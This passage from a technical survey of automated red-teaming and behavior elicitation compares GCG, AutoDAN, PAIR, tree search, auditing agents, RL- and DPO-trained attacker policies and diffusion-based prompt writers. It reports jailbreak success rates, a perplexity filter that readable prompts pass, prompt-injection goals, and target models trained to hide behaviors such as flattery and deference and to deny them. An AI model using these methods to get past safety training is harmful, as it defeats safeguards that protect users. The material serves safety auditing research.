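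$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[S_r(x,y^{(k)})-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}S_r(x,y^{(j)})\Big]\,\nabla_x\log p_m(y^{(k)}\mid x)$$

As in GRPO, responses that score above average become more likely and the rest less likely, but here the gradient changes the tokens of one prompt rather than the weights of a policy.

On 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, the new objective raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. The same judge guided the search and scored the results, so some of the gain could come from prompts that suit that judge. When the objective was combined with projected gradient descent, a different judge guided the search. Success on Gemma 1.1 7B still rose from 54% to 84%, but success on Llama 2 7B rose only from 17% to 22%.

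The choice of string can also make a target look safer than it is. Against a version of Llama 3 8B with an added defense, GCG succeeded on 2% of requests with the string loss and on 23% with the judge's score.

Two further experiments by Geisler and colleagues show where the gain comes from. In the first, they added one randomly sampled response to the fixed string, and success on Llama 3 stayed at about 35%, probably because nearly all early samples fail and give the search little guidance. Success rose to 56% when the search also kept a successful response, and to 73% when it added the target's most likely response. In the second experiment, they chose token swaps at random instead of using the gradient, and used the new objective only to pick the best candidate. This still beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin, so having a good objective for choosing among candidates mattered more than using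 the gradient to propose them.

### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search needs no gradients. It keeps a population of prompts, scores each one, and builds the next generation from the better ones. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, start from a prompt that people had written by hand and have a language model reword it many times to form the first population. Each generation then goes through these steps:

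1. Score every prompt. This score, the prompt's fitness, is the log-probability of a fixed string, as in GCG.
2. Copy the few fittest prompts unchanged into the next generation.
3. Choose parents for the remaining places at random, with fitter prompts more likely to be chosen.
4. Cross over some pairs of parents by exchanging sentences between them.
5. Mutate some of the results by having the language model reword them.

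AutoDAN also works on single words. It scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, then replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with the high-scoring words. Without this word-level step, the best score soon stopped improving.

Each generation of evolutionary search requires one scoring pass per prompt and one language model call per rewording. Computing the scores requires grey-box access. An auditor with black-box access could use a judge's score as the fitness instead, but if every prompt in the population scores zero, the search has no basis for choosing among them. When fitness depends on a fixed string, evolutionary search is also as poorly suited to rubrics as GCG is.

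On Llama 2 7B, AutoDAN succeeded on 66% of harmful requests and GCG on 43%, as judged by another language model. AutoDAN took 715 seconds per request on one graphics processor, compared with 922 for GCG. At that rate, AutoDAN would take about 8 hours to search for 40 behaviors. Its prompts were also close to ordinary text, while GCG's tend to be strings of unrelated tokens. The average perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, was 54 for AutoDAN's prompts and about 1,030 for GCG's. A filter that rejects high-perplexity input reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 2 to zero and left AutoDAN's unchanged. Readable prompts also matter for audits of ordinary use, because a model's response to a prompt that no user would write is weak evidence of how it will respond to users.

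Much of AutoDAN's success depended on its starting prompt. The handwritten prompt alone succeeded on about 3% of requests, but a simple genetic algorithm reached 42% starting from that prompt and 28% starting from a plain instruction of similar length. Adding rewording by a language model raised the success rate to 58%, and adding the word-level search raised it to 66%. An auditor looking for an unusual behavior may have no tested prompt to start from. Liu and colleagues also found that the search did badly when Llama 2 had a strong system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation.

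These rates for gradient and evolutionary search all come from older open models with at most 8 billion parameters. They are better evidence of how the methods compare than of how well the methods would work on a large model today.

### Refinement by a language model

A judge's score shows that a prompt failed, while the target's response often shows why. Suppose the target has named Canberra as the capital of Australia, and the first objection just contradicts it. The target repeats its answer and adds that Parliament sits there. A language model that reads this reply can write a new objection disputing the point about Parliament, which a random swap of tokens would almost never produce.

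*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a loop called PAIR. An attacker language model receives the description and writes a prompt. The target answers it, and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker gets the prompt, the response and the score, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again. The attacker sees the whole history, but the target sees only the current prompt. PAIR needs only black-box access to the target.

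Chao and colleagues ran 30 such loops for each behavior, with at most three tries per loop, for a maximum of 90 queries. They found that many short loops generally worked better than a few long ones. With these settings, the first tries across the 30 loops are repeated sampling, and only the second and third tries in each loop involve refinement.

PAIR succeeded on 48% of 100 harmful requests with GPT-4, 73% with Gemini Pro and 88% with Vicuna 13B, but only 4% with Llama 2 7B and 3% and 0% with two early Claude models. When a target refuses every version of a request in much the same words, the attacker probably learns little from its replies. The paper reports an average of 23.7 queries per success for GPT-4, excluding failed requests. If each failed request used all 90 queries, PAIR used about 58 queries per request, or about 121 per success.

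In the same tests, GCG succeeded on 2% of requests for Llama 2 7B. Zou and colleagues report 56% for GCG on that model, Liu and colleagues 43%, and Geisler and colleagues 32%. The tests used different requests, system prompts and judges, so a search method's success rate means little without the conditions of the test. Chao and colleagues kept the model's default system prompt, which Liu and colleagues left out, and chose a strict judge that missed 47% of the successes that human experts had found in a trial set.

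*Tree of Attacks* (2023) adds branching and pruning to this loop. The attacker writes b revisions of each prompt instead of one. A filter removes off-topic revisions before they use a query. An evaluator scores the responses to the rest, and only the w best prompts go on to the next round, for up to d rounds. Each round uses at most w × b queries. PAIR is the special case with one revision per prompt and no pruning. In the paper's experiments, branching raised the success rate and pruning reduced the number of queries. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes the procedure as a beam search, a standard technique that keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each step. Its evaluator gives scores from 0 to 10, which distinguish near misses from complete failures.

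Refinement is still used. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) applies a tree search to whole conversations with very large recent models. Each branch is a different way to continue the conversation, and the attacker is a model with 671 billion parameters. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) uses both PAIR and tree search. It also reports that an attacker model with its own safety training may refuse to write the prompts, a problem that token swaps don't have. Such refusals are less likely when an auditor is searching for behaviors such as wrongful deference.

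### Auditing agents

PAIR repeats one fixed loop. Since 2025, researchers have also given the whole investigation to an agent, a prompted language model that plans its own probes, converses with the target, uses tools and revises its ideas. Anthropic used such agents in 2025 to investigate the original version of the model that puts chocolate in recipes, as human teams had done before. Later that year it released Petri, an open-source agent that expands a short written instruction, called a seed, into a multi-turn conversation with the target.

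Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or deferring to users who are wrong. Half the copies learned the behavior from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit to its behavior, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

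The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted to find the hidden behavior but not told what it was. It could set system prompts, send messages and continue conversations. After writing 25,000 tokens, it gave ten guesses, and another model checked whether any was right. Each overall success rate is based on 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Runs with a correct guess |
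|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Text completion, batch version | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, batch version | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, batch version | 51.6% |

In text completion, the target continues a passage of plain text outside the chat format. In prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the target's reply. The basic versions of these three tools gave the agent one sample at a time and brought no improvement, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. In the batch versions, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts, runs them all on the target and returns the results to the agent. The batch versions did better partly because the agent seldom used the basic ones. It never tried basic text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The best results came from adding a form of repeated sampling to the agent, which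 is consistent with the advantage of many short loops in PAIR.

The improvement depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. With batch text completion, the agent guessed correctly in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behavior from documents. On models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against admitting their behavior, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which kind of training best resembles a real model with an unwanted behavior. Even at their best, tools that read or alter the target's internal activations did worse than the batch tools, so this agent gained little from white-box access.

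The result for Petri depends on the behavior too. The agent recognized deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries, compared with 17 with chat alone. That behavior often appears only after several turns, and Petri holds longer conversations. For a model that withholds information to protect animals, the summaries lowered the number from 60 to 37 of 64. Agents that had read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the others, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. The test used Petri's default seeds, which are mostly about high-stakes sabotage. An auditor would write seeds for her own 40 descriptions, and the 30.9% does not measure how well that would work.

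All these rates measure whether an agent can name a behavior that nobody has described to it. The auditor has an easier task because she already has the description. Agents often struggled to find the right idea. For example, one model grows more and more cheerful during a conversation. The summaries described its rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

Sheshadri and colleagues checked their own training in a way that is closer to the auditor's task. An automated pipeline wrote 50 scenarios designed to bring out each model's known behavior, and a classifier scored the responses. All 56 models showed their behavior more strongly than the original Llama did. The generated scenarios brought out these behaviors without any search, but the researchers had trained them in on purpose, and naturally occurring behaviors may be harder to bring out.

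### What a search leaves behind

| Method | Access | Work for one behavior | Work for 40 behaviors | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | White-box | 256,000 forward passes | About 10 million | One string of tokens |
| AutoDAN | Grey-box | About 12 minutes on one processor | About 8 hours | A population of prompts |
| PAIR | Black-box | Up to 90 queries | Up to 3,600 | A prompt and a record of failed tries |
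| Agent, as in AuditBench | Black-box | 25,000 tokens written | 1 million tokens | A transcript and a list of guesses |

The rows use different units, so they can't be used to rank the searches by how much work they take. But in every row the work grows in proportion to the number of behaviors, because none of these searches changes the weights of the model that writes the prompts.

A prompt found for one set of requests sometimes works on others. Zou and colleagues searched for one string that would work on 25 harmful requests at once with Llama 2 7B. It succeeded on 88% of those requests and on 84% of 100 others, while separate searches for single requests succeeded on 56%. Such a search can take as much computation as 25 separate ones, since each candidate needs scoring on up to 25 requests, but each further request then needs no search. AutoDAN's prompts were less reusable. On Llama 2,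 a prompt made for one request worked on about 30% of the next 20. However, all these requests test the same behavior, complying where the model should refuse. A prompt that makes a target comply has no obvious use against a target that forgets a user's preferences, so the auditor can expect such reuse only among the test cases of one description.

Some newer systems keep strategies as well as prompts. AutoDAN-Turbo, one of the methods in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, collects strategies in a warm-up stage, then retrieves suitable ones for the attacker model to use when it writes a new prompt. *RedTWIZ* (2025) keeps a tree of strategies, drops branches whose success rate falls too low, and reuses the tree on new targets. Its researchers built the tree in conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it worked considerably better on Llama models. Both systems store what they have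 learned as text, which the attacker model must reread each time.

*RedTWIZ* also describes a way to train a single prompt-writing model on the results of many separate searches. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as an attacker on outputs from cases where a large attacker model, DeepSeek V3, had succeeded.

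## Training one policy for many behaviors

The earliest models trained to write attack prompts took no description of a target behavior as input and searched for harmful output of any kind. They tended to settle on one or a few kinds of prompt, a problem called mode collapse that still affects elicitation policies.

### Attackers trained for harm in general

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, looked for questions that would make a chatbot give offensive replies. The chatbot ran on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier scored its replies. They first sampled half a million questions from a second copy of Gopher, which was given only the start of a list of questions to ask someone, and 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply. They fine-tuned the second copy on the questions that drew offensive replies,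 then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the classifier's score.

When the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model was weak, the trained model got offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied and as difficult as those written by paid human testers, but they got offensive replies less often.

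In symbols, an attacker of this kind maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi,\;y\sim p_m(\cdot\mid x)}[S(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Without the penalty, a policy that writes the single best prompt every time is optimal. The reward itself therefore favors collapse. The penalty works against it only by holding the policy near a reference model that may be poor at the task.

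Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added rewards for novelty. A prompt earned less if it resembled earlier ones in wording, measured by shared word sequences, or in meaning, measured by the similarity of sentence embeddings. They also rewarded randomness in the policy's output. Simpler ways to increase variety worked less well in their tests on GPT-2. A heavier KL penalty gave more varied prompts that succeeded less often, and raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 added much less variety than the novelty rewards did. The reward for randomness also had little effect by itself. A random policy can keep drawing from the same few prompts, which the novelty rewards discourage by comparing each prompt with earlier ones.

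With these rewards, a policy of only 137 million parameters found 196 prompts that drew replies from Llama 2 7B that a classifier labeled toxic. Some of the published examples look like classifier mistakes. The classifier gave a 51% probability of toxicity to a reply in which Llama declines to describe playing college football and claims that football is not a real activity, and 94% to a reply telling the user that a language model cannot become a doctor. Novelty rewards push a policy toward unusual prompts, and some of these may score well only because the classifier misrates a harmless reply. *DiveR-CT* (2024) also reports that novelty rewards based on past prompts encourage variety less effectively as training continues.

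### Giving the policy a goal

When a policy receives a description of the behavior to elicit, it can no longer rely on one favorite prompt for every case. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write thousands of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for the judge. One harmless goal is to make the target model urge the user to exercise every day, and the judge checks whether the reply does so. Another is to make the target answer like a pirate. The policy receives the goal and a weak example prompt, and it earns reward for achieving the goal and for staying close to the example.

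In a multi-step version, the policy makes several tries at each goal and also earns reward for differing from its earlier tries. Two tries at one goal naturally share a subject, so Beutel and colleagues represent each prompt as a vector φ and remove the part that lies along the directions of the goals. The reward for try T is then

$$1-\max_{t<T}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(x_t),\,\phi_{\text{style}}(x_T)\big)$$

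where φ_style is what remains of the vector and sim is the cosine similarity. A try earns little if its style closely matches that of any earlier one.

Two experiments on GPT-4 Turbo show that the reward also has to depend on the goal. One tested prompt injection, where the policy hides an instruction in a web page or tool output. The only measure of success was the judge's answer about the goal. On 1,102 goals left out of training, the untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time, the trained one 32%, and the multi-step version 42%. The prompts remained almost as varied as the untrained attacker's.

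The other experiment tried to elicit unsafe replies. The success score was the average of the goal judge's score and a general moderation classifier's score, so an unsafe reply that missed the goal could still get half the maximum score. According to the moderation classifier, the single-step policy succeeded 89% of the time, but it met its stated goal only 15% of the time. The multi-step policies met theirs 3% of the time. A policy trained on the moderation score alone succeeded 96% of the time, with almost no variety, and never met its goal. The policies given goals had learned to ignore them most of the time. Beutel and colleagues mention multiplying the two scores instead, which would give no reward to an unsafe reply that missed the goal but would also make zero rewards more common.

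### The objective for arbitrary descriptions

Li and colleagues extended the input to exact strings and open-ended rubrics. For strings, their policy π_θ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;x\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid y)}\big[\log p_m(y\mid x)\big]+\beta_1 H(\pi_\theta)-\beta_2 H(\pi_\theta,p_m)$$

The first term is the elicitation reward, the log-probability that the target m gives the wanted response y. The entropy H(π_θ) is the average of −log π_θ(x|y), which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many prompts. The cross-entropy H(π_θ, p_m) is the average of −log p_m(x), which is high when the prompts are unnatural, meaning that the target assigns them low probability. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much variety and naturalness matter relative to success.

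If both weights are one, the terms combine by Bayes' rule into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\log p_m(y)-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid y)\,\|\,p_m(\cdot\mid y)\big)\Big]$$

The policy affects only the KL term, which is zero when the policy equals the posterior p_m(x|y). For other weights, with β₁ above zero, the best policy is

$$\pi^{*}(x\mid y)\ \propto\ p_m(y\mid x)^{1/\beta_1}\;p_m(x)^{\beta_2/\beta_1}$$

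With both weights at one, a prompt that is a thousand times less natural than another must be a thousand times as effective to be equally probable. In an experiment on web text, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1, so the less natural prompt needs to be only about twice as effective. The policy is therefore optimized mostly for effective prompts and only weakly for natural ones.

### Training the policy in stages

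Training begins with fine-tuning on reversed prompt-response pairs, which produces a reverse model that writes a prompt for a given response. Li and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B both as the target and as the starting point for the policy. For the jailbreak tests, they took the first message of each conversation in WildChat, a collection of real users' chats with ChatGPT, and removed near-duplicates. They then paired each remaining message with the target's most probable response, which gave 110,163 pairs.

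Rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO) then train the policy to favor prompts with higher p_m(y|x). The policy needed several rounds for exact harmful strings, because these strings differ greatly from the ordinary responses in the fine-tuning data.

With too many rounds of training, the policies' success could drop sharply after a period of improvement, and they began to produce gibberish. Li and colleagues suspect that the training data had lost its variety by then. If all the candidate prompts are nearly the same, the pairs contain little information about which kinds of prompt work better, and the policy may learn from accidental differences in wording.

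Policy size mattered less than you might expect. A 1-billion-parameter policy got the 8-billion-parameter target to produce every harmful string in the test set, but it needed 10 rounds of DPO. The larger policy reached 99% after 4 rounds. On harmful behaviors, the small policy reached 84% and the larger one 100%.

### Collapse onto repetition and the Frank–Wolfe rounds

A policy that receives a description of each behavior as input can't write the same prompt for all of them, but it can still use the same template. Some of the policies that Li and colleagues trained with DPO learned to put the wanted text into the prompt and ask the target model to repeat it, which works for almost any string.

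DPO can't easily correct this by giving more weight to variety. Its single parameter β controls both of the added terms, so it approximately maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p_m(y\mid x)]+\beta\,\big(H(\pi_\theta)-H(\pi_\theta,p_m)\big)$$

Raising β increases the pressure for variety and the pull toward natural text by the same amount. To separate the two, Li and colleagues repeat the training several times and penalize the prompts that earlier policies favor. In round i, the reward is

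$$\log p_m(y\mid x)-\lambda\,\log\bar\pi^{(i-1)}(x\mid y),\qquad \lambda=\beta_1-\beta_2$$

where the policy with the bar is the average of the policies from the earlier rounds. DPO then uses β₂ as its own parameter, and each round starts again from the fine-tuned reverse model.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and a prompt that asks for repetition makes the wanted text almost certain, with a log-probability of −0.1. If the earlier policies give that prompt a log-probability of −20, its reward is −0.1 + 10 = 9.9. A natural lead-in may give the text a log-probability of only −2, but if the earlier policies give the lead-in a log-probability of −60, its reward is −2 + 30 = 28. The new round of training therefore favors the lead-in.

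The method is named after Frank–Wolfe optimization, a 1956 technique that replaces a curved objective with a straight-line approximation at the current point, solves the easier problem, and moves part of the way to the solution. Here the curved part is the extra entropy, (β₁−β₂)H. Its slope with respect to the probability of a prompt x is −(β₁−β₂)(log π(x|y)+1), which is the penalty apart from a constant. The averaging corresponds to moving part of the way.

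Li and colleagues tested the stages on 4,096 passages that the target had written as continuations of web text. The scores below are log-probabilities of the passages, so values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Average score | Best-of-k score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
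| Rounds 1 to 4 combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO improved the average score and cut the entropy by more than half. Round 2 scored worse than the reverse model it started from, but the combined policy had the best top score because prompts from one round could succeed on passages where prompts from another failed. The combined policy is therefore better for an auditor who draws many prompts and keeps the best one, while the DPO policy is better for one who can send only a single prompt. Most of the gain over nine rounds came in the first four.

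One passage described the weight, range and classification of the red panda. The DPO policy wrote a prompt that already contained most of the passage. The policy from a later round wrote a list of common names and measurements, and the policy from another round wrote the opening of a news report about a study of red pandas. Any of these different strategies might lead the target model to produce the description.

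The evidence of variety is weaker for harmful strings. The entropy rose from 0.107 after DPO to 3.416 for the combined policy, but the published example from each of the four rounds is some form of request to repeat the string, and the later ones contain misspellings and repeated phrases. High entropy can come from loose wording as well as from new strategies. When Beutel and colleagues tried the novelty method of Hong and colleagues, the measured variety was also fairly high, but the prompts looked much alike to a human reader.

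The penalty also works badly if the earlier policy has collapsed so far that it gives high probability to only a few prompts, because slightly reworded copies of them then escape the penalty. For the jailbreak tests, Li and colleagues ran 15 DPO rounds within each Frank–Wolfe round and used the policy from the second DPO round for the penalty because it was still varied. Penalizing old prompts also doesn't ensure that the policy will find new ones. *DiveR-CT* similarly argues that training a policy to match each prompt's probability to its reward gives the policy no incentive to look for kinds of prompt it hasn't yet found.

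### Two stages for rubrics

A rubric doesn't specify which words the target should produce, so Li and colleagues divide the task between two models. The first writes a response that would satisfy the rubric. The second, the reverse model, writes a prompt to elicit that response. For the wrongful objection, the first model might write "You're right, the capital must be Sydney," and the reverse model would write an objection that leads to it. Li and colleagues study only single prompts, so the auditor would also have to give the reverse model the earlier turns of the conversation.

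The first model's training data comes from the existing pairs of prompts and responses. GPT-4o mini writes a question about each response, and another language model, the verifier, answers it. The first model is fine-tuned to reproduce the response from the question and answer, then refined with DPO and Frank–Wolfe rounds. The reward in these rounds is log p_v(a|r,y), the log-probability that the verifier v gives the wanted answer a to question r after reading response y. Computing this reward doesn't require querying the target, whose probabilities are used only to train the second model, as before.

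Early on, Li and colleagues also tried a single-stage policy that writes prompts directly from the rubric. In a test on ordinary conversations, its prompts gave the wanted answer an average log-probability of −1.13 (a typical probability of 32%), the same as fine-tuning alone. The two-stage version scored −0.70 (50%), slightly better than the −0.77 (46%) of the prompts that had originally produced the responses.

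Part of the explanation may be that the single-stage reward scores only the target's most probable response to each prompt. If a better prompt makes a suitable response ten times as likely but another response remains the most probable, the reward doesn't change. In two-stage training, any increase in p_m(y|x) raises the policy's reward, even when y is still rare. Later researchers tried to give single-stage training a similarly dense reward through the propensity bound, a lower bound on how strongly the target shows the behavior.

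Like gradient search with a fixed string, the two-stage route gives a prompt no credit if the target satisfies the rubric with a differently worded response. Sampling many responses from the first model reduces the problem, but the policy still depends on that model to predict how the target would show the behavior.

### How much the refinement adds

The table gives success rates for the best of 25 prompts. The rubrics for hallucinations came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and the policy had to make the target support a wrong answer. The rubrics for aberrant behaviors came from a psychiatric manual and described traits such as compulsive repetition.

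| Task | Test items | Fine-tuned only | After DPO | Combined rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful strings | 574 | 2.6% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Harmful behaviors | 50 | 42% | 98% | 98% |
| Hallucination rubrics | 3,600 | 81.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| Aberrant-behavior rubrics | 3,804 | 75.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

DPO greatly improved elicitation of exact strings but helped little with rubrics. Only one output matches an exact string, and ordinary prompts on the right subject almost never produce it. Asking the model to repeat the string works, and a policy that has learned to do this for one string can do it for the others.

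Many outputs can satisfy a rubric, and an ordinary prompt on the subject sometimes elicits one. One rubric required the target to support the myth that red makes bulls angry. The policy generated a question about which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and the target replied that the cape's movement and color are designed to stimulate the bull's instinct to charge. A reverse model can write questions like this without further training.

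Taking the best of 25 tries also hides some of the difference between fine-tuning and the full method. If all the hallucination rubrics were equally hard, fine-tuning's 81.7% success rate in 25 tries would correspond to 6.6% per try, and the full method's 85.2% to 7.4%. On the same assumption, the rate per try for harmful strings would rise from 0.1% to 16%. Real items differ in difficulty, and those that still fail after 25 tries may be ones that the target almost never satisfies. In both rubric tasks, the full method removed about a fifth of the failures that fine-tuning had left.

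When Li and colleagues pooled 25 prompts from each of three rounds, for 75 tries in total, the hallucination rate rose to 93%. They don't report a rate for 75 tries from the fine-tuned model alone, so it isn't clear how much of the rise came from the variety of the rounds and how much from the extra sampling.

The rubric results also depend on what counts as showing the behavior. One hallucination rubric required the target to support the claim that a vampire's bite turns you into a vampire. The prompt was a first-person story about having been bitten, and the target played along by inventing an enzyme in vampire saliva. This is stronger evidence that the target will continue a fiction than that it believes the claim. The published prompts for aberrant behaviors from the three refined policies all ask the target to rewrite a passage, two of them from the perspective of someone with the trait,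 so a target that does this well is following an instruction. An auditor who wanted to know how the target behaves in its own voice would need a rubric that rules out fiction and role-play.

The near-perfect rates on harmful strings and behaviors measure success on items very close to the ones in training, because Li and colleagues made the 5,000 DPO training examples for each task by showing a language model items from the test set and asking for more like them. They also checked whether the policy had merely copied attacks written by WildChat users. When they fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of machine-written conversations, instead, the final policy still succeeded on all 50 harmful behaviors.

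### The comparison with gradient search

Li and colleagues' headline result is 100% on harmful behaviors, compared with 56% for GCG, a gradient search method. For exact strings, the figures are 98.8% and 57%. But the GCG figures come from Zou and colleagues, who tested Llama 2 on a different split of the data, so the difference could come from the target or the test items as well as from the method.

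They also list another per-instance method, Adaptive Attacks, that reached 100% on harmful behaviors. Since both methods scored the maximum on the 50 test items, the test can't show which is stronger. Another of their tables gives the DPO policy 98%, which is one behavior fewer. Their GPT-4-based judge also produces some false positives, but they kept it for comparability with earlier work.

The policy's clearer advantage is that its prompts are mostly readable text, unlike GCG's, and at most 128 tokens long, shorter than those of Adaptive Attacks. The prompts also work to some extent on models that were not used in training.

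Using a fixed target string was also a problem here. For harmful behaviors, the string was the usual compliant opening, and the policy could earn a high reward from responses that weren't harmful. Li and colleagues therefore had to add a judge's score to the reward.

### Sampling prompts from a diffusion model

The reverse model exists because ordinary language models write from left to right, so they can continue a prompt but can't easily fill in the prompt that came before a response. A diffusion language model works differently. It starts from a text in which every token is blank and fills in the blanks over many steps, in any order. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses this to get a reverse model without training one:

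1. Put 64 blank tokens in front of the wanted response.
2. Let the diffusion model predict the blanks and keep the predictions it is most confident about.
3. Restore the wanted response wherever the model has changed it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no blanks remain.

The prompt is the finished text that precedes the response. The procedure produces it without using the target, so the auditor can send the same prompts to any model. Pretraining replaces the auditor's training run. The procedure also approximates something slightly different from the reverse model of Li and colleagues, because it draws on how prompts and responses go together in text generally, while theirs learns from the responses of one particular target.

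The experiments used a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters to write 2,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviors. On three ordinary open models, at least one prompt worked for every behavior, as it did for best-of-N sampling with 2,000 random changes to each request. On three versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against attacks, the diffusion prompts succeeded on 98%, 100% and 88% of behaviors, compared with 6%, 77% and 2% for best-of-N. On GPT-5, with 100 prompts per behavior and minimal reasoning, the diffusion prompts succeeded on 53% and best-of-N on 13%. The diffusion model can write entirely different requests that lead to the same response, while random changes to one request leave it stated in much the same way.

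The number of tries matters when comparing these rates with those of Li and colleagues. A prompt writer that succeeds on 0.23% of tries will almost certainly succeed within 2,000, but has less than a 6% chance within 25. The paper says its method uses orders of magnitude less computation than competing attacks, but it counts only the computation for writing the prompts and not for running the target, which in the main experiment means 200,000 responses per model. An auditor paying for access to a commercial model would spend more on those responses than on writing the prompts.

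The analysis in the paper uses the formula for pass@k, with α as the probability that a single prompt from the diffusion model works. The paper then gives a lower bound on α. Let q be a reference distribution over prompts and responses, which you can think of as the text that all the models learned from. Suppose the diffusion model's prompts for the wanted response differ from those of q by at most ε₁ in total probability, and the target's responses to any prompt differ from q's by at most ε₂. Then

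$$\alpha\ \ge\ q(S_{\tau+\varepsilon_2}\mid y^*)-\varepsilon_1$$

Here S is the set of prompts whose expected score under q is at least τ+ε₂, where τ is the score that counts as success. If 5% of the prompts that go with the response in q are in S and ε₁ is 2%, then α is at least 3%. The bound gives no guarantee when the share of successful prompts is smaller than ε₁, as it often will be for rare behaviors. Safety training also deliberately moves a target away from ordinary text, which makes ε₂ larger. The paper's measured success on hardened models is therefore stronger evidence than the bound.

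Some of the results fit the analysis. Diffusion models trained on more text did better on the hardened targets. Versions tuned to follow instructions did badly, apparently because the tuning had taught them to answer prompts and made them worse at reconstructing prompts. An auditor using the method should choose a base model without that tuning.

The paper also tested steering the process with the target's own probabilities. At each step, the diffusion model proposed several versions of the prompt, and the method kept the one most likely to elicit the wanted response. Once the extra queries were counted, steering did no better than drawing more prompts without it. The targets in that test were already easy to elicit from, so steering had little room to help. The paper cites later work in which preference optimization of the diffusion model itself raised success further, much as DPO did for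 the reverse model of Li and colleagues.

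## Getting a training signal when the behavior is rare

An auditor working from a rubric gets feedback only from the judge's scores. When the behavior is rare, nearly all of these scores are zero, so they provide almost no signal for reinforcement learning.

Suppose the target gives up a correct answer once in 10,000 tries, and the policy writes 64 objections per group. The chance that a group contains any success is

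$$1-(1-0.0001)^{64}\approx 0.6\%$$

In the other 99.4% of groups, the rewards are all equal, so GRPO gets no gradient from them. If the training also penalizes drift from a reference model, only that penalty acts on the policy in those groups, pulling it back toward where it started. A run of 400 groups takes 25,600 tries and should contain two or three successes, with an 8% chance of none. A lone success gets an advantage of almost 8, which strongly raises the probability of everything in that objection, including the parts that didn't contribute to its success. Larger groups don't solve this, since the auditor would need about 30,000 tries per group for a 95% chance of seeing one success.

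Rates this low still matter to a developer. Jones and colleagues point out that a model can give only safe responses in a small test and then fail once it handles billions of requests. At a rate of one in 10,000, a billion similar requests would produce the behavior 100,000 times.

A judge that gives partial credit helps with some behaviors, but it helps little when the target model was trained to refuse, because a refusal scores zero no matter how close the prompt came to working.

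### The propensity bound

In June 2025, Chowdhury, Schwettmann and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, proposed a denser reward called the propensity bound (PRBO) in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. On 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, Transluce describes it as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet criteria written in ordinary language.

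The method draws responses from a different model, the proposal, which shows the behavior readily. The judge scores each response, and the method corrects the reward for how likely the real target would have been to produce that response. For the wrongful objection, the proposal could be the same target with a system prompt telling it to agree with the user. This proposal gives in often, so the auditor learns something about the prompt being tested from nearly every sample.

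To derive the bound, shift the judge's score so that it runs from −100 for complete failure to 0 for complete success, and call the shifted score s(x,y). With a positive weight λ, define

$$Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_m(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{\lambda s(x,y)}\big]$$

A complete success contributes 1 to this average. With λ = 1.1, a complete failure contributes e^(−110), which is practically zero, so Z(x) is close to the probability that the target shows the behavior in full. Sampling from the target would almost always miss those cases. Importance weighting rewrites the same average over responses from the proposal q, with each response weighted by how much more or less probable it is under the target:

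$$Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{p_m(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,e^{\lambda s(x,y)}\right]$$

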